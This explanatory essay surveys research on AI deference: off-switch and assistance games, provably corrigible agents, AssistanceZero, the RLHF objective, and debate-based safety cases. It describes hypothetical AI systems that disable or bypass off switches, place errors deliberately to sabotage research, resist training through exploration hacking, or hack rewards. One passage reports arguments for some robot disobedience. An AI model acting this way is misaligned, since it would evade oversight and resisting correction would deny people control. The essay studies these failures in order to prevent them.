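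Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when U is −10. The robot therefore gains from leaving the switch alone, even though it expects the action to do good.

This reasoning depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the robot treated a press of the switch as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would never beat the better of the two alternatives.

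People also make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. In general, if the robot assigns probability p (at least one half) to the good outcome, waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. So the robot in this example defers only if it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

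Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of error, in which people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is larger when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. The right-hand term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. When the robot is confident and the human is unreliable, Δ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

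Designers can't avoid the problem by making every robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too unsure defers readily but is too inefficient to be very useful.

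### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

If the robot's prior assigns probability 1 to U = +10 when in fact U = −10, the robot values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 − 10e, where e is the probability it assigns to human error. If it believes the human is infallible, it is indifferent between the two. If it allows for any human error, it acts, and the human loses 10. The theorem's inequality still holds, but the robot no longer expects any advantage from waiting.

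Milder overconfidence can have the same effect. Suppose the true probability of a good outcome is 0.6, the robot puts it at 0.96, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot values acting at 9.2 and waiting at 9.1, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting. With a perfectly rational human, the robot would have waited, because it still gave the bad outcome some probability. The guarantee therefore holds for many wrong priors if the human never errs, but for far fewer if the human sometimes does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, for several models of imperfectly rational humans, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also notes that the usual assumption of a prior known to both players is unlikely to hold in practice.

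Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that uncertainty isn't enough to make a machine defer to a human if the truth lies outside the possibilities the machine considers. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine calculates the value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

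In 5% of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in these games, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. No other game can yield more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever advice they give. Adding a shutdown command after the risky action doesn't help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey the command. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores the recommendation. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can take a route on which it never receives the command, the faulty version takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the working version shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would have received by continuing from that point works if the detour slightly lowers the machine's total reward, but fails if the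 detour slightly raises it.

The earlier theorems assume that the machine draws correct conclusions about θ from what it sees, so they do not cover these cases. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for occasions when such assumptions have failed. He recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, much like the filters designed for logic-based agents, and goals that give the machine no incentive to remove the module. He thinks assistance games could describe such a system.

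Other researchers have defended some disobedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, argues that a robot with a perfect model of the human can always do better than one that obeys blindly. It also finds that a robot whose model leaves out things the human cares about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more and still outperforms a blindly obedient robot. The paper therefore recommends richer models and, for now, designs that err on the side of obedience. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the disagreement as whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug.

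A richer model would help in Carey's game if it included the possibility of the sign error. Carey answers that no machine can reason about every possible world and set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, some of which will contain mistakes. This seems right, and it matters more for an off switch than for most features. Even if a machine's model is correct 99% of the time, people are most likely to try to switch it off in the remaining 1%.

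A related objection concerns what happens when the machine has finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay explaining a criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical AI that sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and is convinced that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to listen to people about colour but not about paperclips, and once it has settled on a colour it has no reason to listen at all. This would do little harm if the machine had learned people's real preferences by then, but the theorem cannot establish whether it had. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar gap in their model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot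 might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

### When each player knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the human knows how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a shared goal. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is in legacy or modern form. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

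| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so this plan is worth 1 overall. The best available plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this plan, the assistant bypasses the person half the time.

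Garber and colleagues proved that an ideal assistant can always defer if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if the assistant knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or letting the assistant communicate more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of just the first digit raised the value of the best plan from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant deferred less often. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal. However, they also constructed games in which adding one message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

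Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise people's payoffs in a model can still be a concern, because those payoffs may leave out things people care about. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, gives four conditions that together ensure an ideal player shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The player must know what the human values and what the human has observed, which leaves it little to learn from a shutdown request. Its own decision must also determine whether it shuts down, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

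### Building deference into the goal

Another way to get deference is to reward it directly, so that it doesn't depend on what the machine believes about the human. Nayebi (2025) obtains his guarantees this way in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi works from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015, which require the agent to shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not cause its own shutdown, build only agents that meet the same conditions, and otherwise pursue its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies these criteria only in specified circumstances and drops the ban on encouraging shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage it.

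Nayebi's agent has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. For example, if task reward lies between −1 and +1 and the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Failing to wait then lowers the sum by 20 points, while the agent could gain at most 19 from truthfulness, reversibility and task reward combined.

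In a single round of a game adapted from Garber and colleagues, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. The result doesn't require the human to be rational, and it holds whatever each player knows. But the agent has to ask before every action. In the file-deletion game, this would lower the value from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant could only ask, though Nayebi's agent can also tell the person which code it has. The result also doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because a careless human might approve harmful actions. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever the evidence they have favours doing so.

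Nayebi also shows that if the learned scores and the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a failure in one round is at most a constant times the size of the error. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so an error of 0.01 points gives a failure probability of at most 3.2%.

The result for many rounds is weak because it can apply only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so that the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. Reinforcement learning typically uses discount factors close to 1, such as 0.99. The limit arises because the result requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task reward. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is always more than four times that weight. Larger weights don't raise the limit,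 because B grows with them.

The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. The formula multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. If γ is 0.05, the multiplier is 168,421 after five rounds and more than 500 billion after ten. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful limit on it unless the error is tiny. Nayebi's online summary of his work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as growing linearly, not exponentially, but the bound is linear only in the size of the error.

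A commenter on the summary raised a different worry, that an agent that ranks its goals strictly and is uncertain about the future will in practice attend only to the top goal, because it can always raise the chance of meeting that goal a little further. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores are checks on a single step, which the agent can satisfy now without predicting anything. The commenter accepted this as a description of the mathematics but said the challenge was to get an actual AI to be short-sighted in the right way.

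*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that N agents, however rational, must in the worst case exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits to agree on M objectives to within ε. Nayebi therefore uses a short list of safety values to keep M small. He also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The design guarantee doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has altered, and Nayebi suggests checking such agents over a limited number of steps.

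### From an exact solution to a trained agent

All these theorems describe agents that solve a stated problem exactly or almost exactly. So do the theorems about debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Garber and colleagues say their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds the optimal policies, and that an algorithm that doesn't may behave differently. Applying a theorem to a trained agent therefore requires evidence that training found a solution, or came close in the respects that matter.

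A high score is weak evidence of this. In the off-switch example, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 2. An agent that bypasses the human in 1% of games scores 5.96 on average, more than 99% of the maximum, yet it breaks the rule the theorem was meant to guarantee. Nayebi's guarantees have a similar gap. His abstract describes the scores as learned to within a small mean squared error, but his theorems require the error to be small in every possible history. Training can make the average error small on the training data, but an agent that maximises the learned scores may then seek out the rare situations where those scores are badly wrong.

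Exact solutions also take a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain that the number of actions the standard method considers grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Their method avoids this growth, still gives an optimal solution, and also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. Even so, earlier experiments typically involved about ten possible goals.

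The designer also controls only one of the two players. In an ideal solution, as in the paperclip example, the human may act partly to teach the machine, but real people may just do the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared payoffs, a machine that takes the human's actions at face value does better with a human who teaches than a machine that interprets them as teaching does with a human who doesn't teach. A machine designed for the ideal solution may therefore be the wrong one for its actual users.

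### AssistanceZero

The largest attempt to train an agent on an assistance game is *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. The human and the assistant build a house on a Minecraft grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though most of the actions are unavailable at any given moment. The researchers tested the assistants on houses kept out of the training data.

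Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build known houses but barely helped when it had to work out the goal. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building to get the points itself.

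The new algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next move, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible plans. In tests with a simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and the new assistant built 27%. The simulated human needed 158 building actions with the new assistant, compared with 200 when working alone.

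A trained assistant's behaviour depends on the model of the human it trained with, so the researchers compared eight human models. The two that chose actions purely to maximise reward, like the rational human in the theorems, were the worst at predicting what real people did. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. Three models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, finishing at most 18% in the same time. The best models combined imitation with planning, and the one the researchers chose finished 44%.

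They then used the chosen human model to compare assistants they had trained in different ways. One learned to predict human building moves, much as autocomplete tools predict code. Another was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts human moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
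| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitating assistant 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Several behaviours emerged that nobody had programmed. For example, if the assistant built the walls too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

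The user study shows that one trained assistant helped its participants, but a second training run might have produced a better or worse assistant. The comparison of algorithms is better evidence about the method. PPO did poorly in four variants, and the researchers trained a separate assistant with each of the eight human models. Most of these assistants helped simulated humans they hadn't trained with. However, the main averages come from 1,000 building sessions per assistant, which measure each assistant precisely but don't show how much assistants trained from different seeds would vary.

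None of these results tests the off-switch theorem, because the game has no off switch. The assistant's response to corrections is encouraging, but mistakes in the game have minor consequences and the human's wishes are always about blocks. The results also don't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF comparison because raters would struggle to compare single moves, for example to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

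Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive, since the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal and not on the person's approval. In Minecraft, the reward does depend on the real goal during training, because the program has the plan and counts the correct blocks. Nobody has such a plan for most of what people ask language models to do. For those tasks, they suggest that another language model could judge whether the assistant had completed a described task, or that hidden tests could check its code. The reward would then be only as accurate as that judge or those tests.

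## Convergence arguments for preference training and debate

In preference training, somebody's judgements supply the reward from the start, so no guarantee can be better than those judgements. Researchers usually support such a guarantee with a convergence argument. They first argue that an agent with the best possible score on the training objective would follow the principle, and then that training produces an agent close to that ideal.

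### What RLHF optimises

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of its responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the original model to give responses that the reward model scores more highly.

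The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets it out, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here r is the score. If two responses have equal scores, people should choose each half the time. They should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 95% of the time if it leads by three. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response a person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

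Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy π, which gives the probability of each response to each prompt, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

π₀ is the model before this last stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The setting β determines how heavily the objective penalises that drift. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and it becomes less trustworthy as the model's responses become less like the ones people compared.

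A standard calculation gives the exact optimum:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model gives an acceptable reply 90% of the time and a forbidden one 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores the forbidden reply two points lower. The ideal agent still gives the forbidden reply about once in 490 answers with β = 0.5, and about once in 200,000 with β = 0.2. The probability never reaches zero, so even perfect optimisation of a correct reward model would not guarantee that the agent always complies.

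Lowering β further would reduce the rate, but it would also make the agent more sensitive to mistakes in the scores. Suppose the starting model also gives a flawed reply once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores that reply three points above the acceptable one. The ideal agent would give the flawed reply about 4% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.7% of the time with β = 0.2.

### From the training recipe to the principle

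Four things must hold, at least approximately, before "this model was trained with RLHF" implies "this model follows the principle":

1. The human or AI judgements favour responses that follow the principle.
2. The reward model also scores responses correctly when nobody has judged anything like them.
3. Training finds a policy close to the optimum.
4. The model behaves in new situations as it did in training.

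Even when judges are right, a single score may not be able to represent their preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that RLHF can only represent transitive preferences. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the reward model captures none of these preferences.

The reward model may also fail on exactly the responses that training seeks out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between a reward model's scores and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. It also describes reward models that reason before scoring. These beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but their advantage often shrank or reversed when researchers trained a policy with them. A good result on held-out comparisons is therefore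 limited evidence for the second assumption.

Small errors in a reward can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching a goal earns a large reward, followed by a very long wait. If the reward function also gives a small reward for a useful step on the way, the optimal agent stays at that step and collects the small reward indefinitely, never reaching the goal.

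Even a correct reward wouldn't determine how the model behaves outside the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training may produce a model that pursues an objective of its own, and that nothing guarantees this objective matches the one used in training. The two only have to agree on the training data. A model that understood it was in training could behave well to keep training from changing its objective. How far good behaviour carries over is partly an empirical question, which researchers study by training models and testing them in unfamiliar situations.

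The remaining assumption, that training reaches the optimum, often goes unstated. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is false in all realistic cases. Under their definition, the trained model must be the best of all possible functions, as measured on the situations it will actually encounter. The shortfall from that ideal is the sum of three non-negative errors, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero. Approximation error arises because no network of limited size can represent every function. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of situations, and optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights.

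That refutes the strict version, but most developers would be content with a model that came close. Maier and colleagues therefore also consider how strong optimisation affects a small discrepancy. Let G be how well a model serves the developer's real goal, and let ξ be the amount by which its training score overstates G. If extreme values are more common in G than in ξ, the models with the highest scores are mostly good ones. If they are more common in ξ, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation can make the real outcome worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

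Maier and colleagues think that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can tell in advance where the turning point lies, they want a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of probability distributions, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure ξ for a real system, so their view of the default is a judgement, not a proven result. Their argument does show that being close to the optimum isn't enough without some knowledge of where the remaining errors are. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly concludes that training can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions but can't give reliable guarantees for open-ended use.

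Developers could respond by testing each trained model before release, as some variants of RLHF do during training. They could also try to design a training objective whose optimum they can prove things about, which is the purpose of debate.

### The debate safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Its alignment team pairs such proofs with separate evidence that the process actually converges. The team chose this approach because it suspects that experiments on current models are too weak as evidence and that full formal verification is too hard.

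*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete argument of this type would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

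The developers would train this agent with a debate game, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coder defending a large change to a program against a critic. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The coder traces through the function, the critic disputes a step that uses a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code, and both systems' rewards depend on the ruling.

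The game is in equilibrium when neither debater could increase its expected reward by changing its policy. The safety case combines a claim about equilibrium with three other claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | Main evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | This training run | Rewards have stopped rising, and the models have not passed over better strategies |
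| At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases | The method | A proof about the game, and trials of the judges |
| With continued training, the error rate in use stays below ε | The deployment | Correctly configured retraining |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The deployment | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take |

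If the developers trained a second agent in the same way, they could reuse the proof about the game. They could also reuse part of the first claim, that models of a realistic size can play the equilibrium strategies. But they would need new evidence that the second run had reached equilibrium, because a theorem about equilibria doesn't show whether a particular pair of trained models has reached one. If the developers moved either agent to a different job, they would have to argue the last two claims again.

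Buhl and colleagues argue for the claim about the method by imagining an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters raise every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. Running this debate would be infeasible, so a proof would have to show that the debate actually run gives nearly the same answers. Other evidence would have to show that the exhaustive debate mostly reaches the truth. They see several ways it might not. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and judges who see only the ends of branches would miss it. They expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts of the case, because random mistakes should average out over training but shared biases will not.

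### Low stakes

The claims about deployment rely on continued retraining instead of assuming that good behaviour carries over to new situations. During deployment, the developers still use debate to assess every answer and action, and they retrain the models on the results at regular intervals. If the agent performs worse on new kinds of question, retraining should correct this, provided nothing irreversible happens first.

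Buhl and colleagues take their definition of low stakes from Christiano. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, it would then be possible to keep the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, within the order of ρk√T. If the objective itself leaves a share ε′ of errors, the bound becomes

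O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is the loss from adapting, and its average per decision shrinks towards zero. The second is the loss from errors that retraining doesn't remove, and its average stays at ρε′. If k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, then after a million decisions, ignoring constant factors, the loss from adapting is up to 10,000ρ and the loss from permanent errors is 1,000ρ. The two are equal at 100 million decisions, and after that the loss from permanent errors is larger.

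The bound depends on convexity, an assumption that neural networks don't satisfy. Convexity roughly means that a learner can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one if it keeps reducing its error. UK AISI hopes that newer branches of learning theory will produce results that better match how networks behave.

The remaining errors may also be deliberate. UK AISI warns that a capable model could choose where to make them, while learning theory usually treats them as randomly scattered. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. The argument works only if the limit on the error rate holds within each run, not just on average. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run. If the error rate is at most 1% in every run, the agent gets at most 10 bad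 actions and can't succeed. But an average of 1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions in total, enough for sabotage in 50 of the runs.

Buhl and colleagues add a check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, its chance of passing five would be one in 100,000. But five debates would be little better than one if the paper passed by exploiting a bias that all the judges shared.

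### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator protocol

Earlier experiments with people had exposed a problem with the claim about the method. In some debate games, a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know to be false but neither can refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test that a factor exists, but finding the right range would mean factoring the number, which no known efficient method can do on an ordinary computer. The opponent therefore has to guess which range to challenge, and almost certainly picks the wrong one.

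In the prover-estimator protocol, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives the probability that each one is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to his error. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only 0.1, so she gains little from an argument that neither of them can check.

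Bob could also defeat honest arguments by doubting everything, so the protocol works only for arguments that survive some doubt. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. (This ρ is unrelated to the cost of a decision.) Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the supportive studies, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning any one of the 50 reverses the majority, so ρ = 50. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims.

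The main result for training is that if Alice can answer the subclaims and her arguments are stable on nearly all questions, then she answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every close enough Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. "Close enough" means that each player is within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of its best payoff, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only if the players are within about 2.4 millionths of their best payoffs, when the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1. Observing that rewards have levelled off is far too imprecise to show that the players are this close.

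Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could judge whether training had succeeded from Alice's average payoff, because a capable Bob keeps it low unless she is usually right. This would be valuable because it would let developers use a theorem about the game to measure one trained agent. In the same example, though, the payoffs of an Alice who is always right and one who is right 95% of the time may differ by only about 12 millionths. If payoffs typically varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring that difference would take tens of millions of debates. A badly trained Bob would also inflate Alice's payoff.

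Bob's computing needs are another difficulty. The proof allows him a program whose size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of more than a billion. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, says that an exponential-time algorithm is probably necessary here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected the proof's main theorem in a revision dated July 2026, because an earlier version had defined stability incorrectly.

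### Why exploration guarantees are missing

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries. If a debater never tries a good counterargument, training can't reward it, and the game may settle short of equilibrium. This could happen by accident, or because the model deliberately avoids some strategies to keep training from strengthening them, which researchers call exploration hacking. In either case rewards level off, as they would at equilibrium, so a plateau in rewards, the most obvious sign of success, doesn't show that the game has reached equilibrium. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to explore too little can resist reinforcement learning.

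The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on substantial reward from strategies they haven't tried. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training hadn't missed much. However, the new training can also miss strategies, so the strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly it searches. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods for examining the models' internals.

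They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly, because scheming has no agreed definition, while whether a model could be earning much more reward is a question about a known objective. That is an advantage if the reward is accurate, but if it is not, better exploration may only help the models find its flaws.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety from their sketch. UK AISI likewise says the field is "currently far from" safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees.

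### Progress in 2026

The theory of the game has improved most. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice for Bob. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and continues the debate there. Suppose Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her. Then at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support her, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. Over five such rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would take more than nine billion judgements if each step had 99 papers or other subclaims.

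In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately instead of on average. Li and colleagues expect such an equilibrium to be much easier to reach by training, which would help with the first claim of the safety case. The equilibrium wouldn't rule out exploration hacking, because a model can still fail to try a strategy that is always best. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Handling less stable arguments will therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

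In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier theory ignored learning and assumed that the debaters already knew how the judge would rule. In training, debaters have to discover this from one verdict at a time. They construct problems that two cooperating debaters would learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes, but that opposing debaters never learn to answer. These problems show that a good equilibrium can exist without competitive training ever finding it, though they don't show that debate fails on typical questions.

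In ordinary online learning, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate approaches 1%. For debate, they prove that for any constant d above 1, there are problems where k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. With d = 10, judges who were wrong 1% of the time could leave the agent wrong about 10% of the time. A developer would therefore need to know how judging errors spread through training, as well as how often judges err.

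Experiments have begun to test debate as a source of training rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with two alternatives, one in which a weaker judge sees only the answer and one in which the judge hears from a single adviser, and finds that debate works better. The paper also cites earlier work on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduces reward hacking when models learn from AI feedback. It leaves for future work tasks that no program can score, where oversight matters most, and whether debate reduces scheming or deception.

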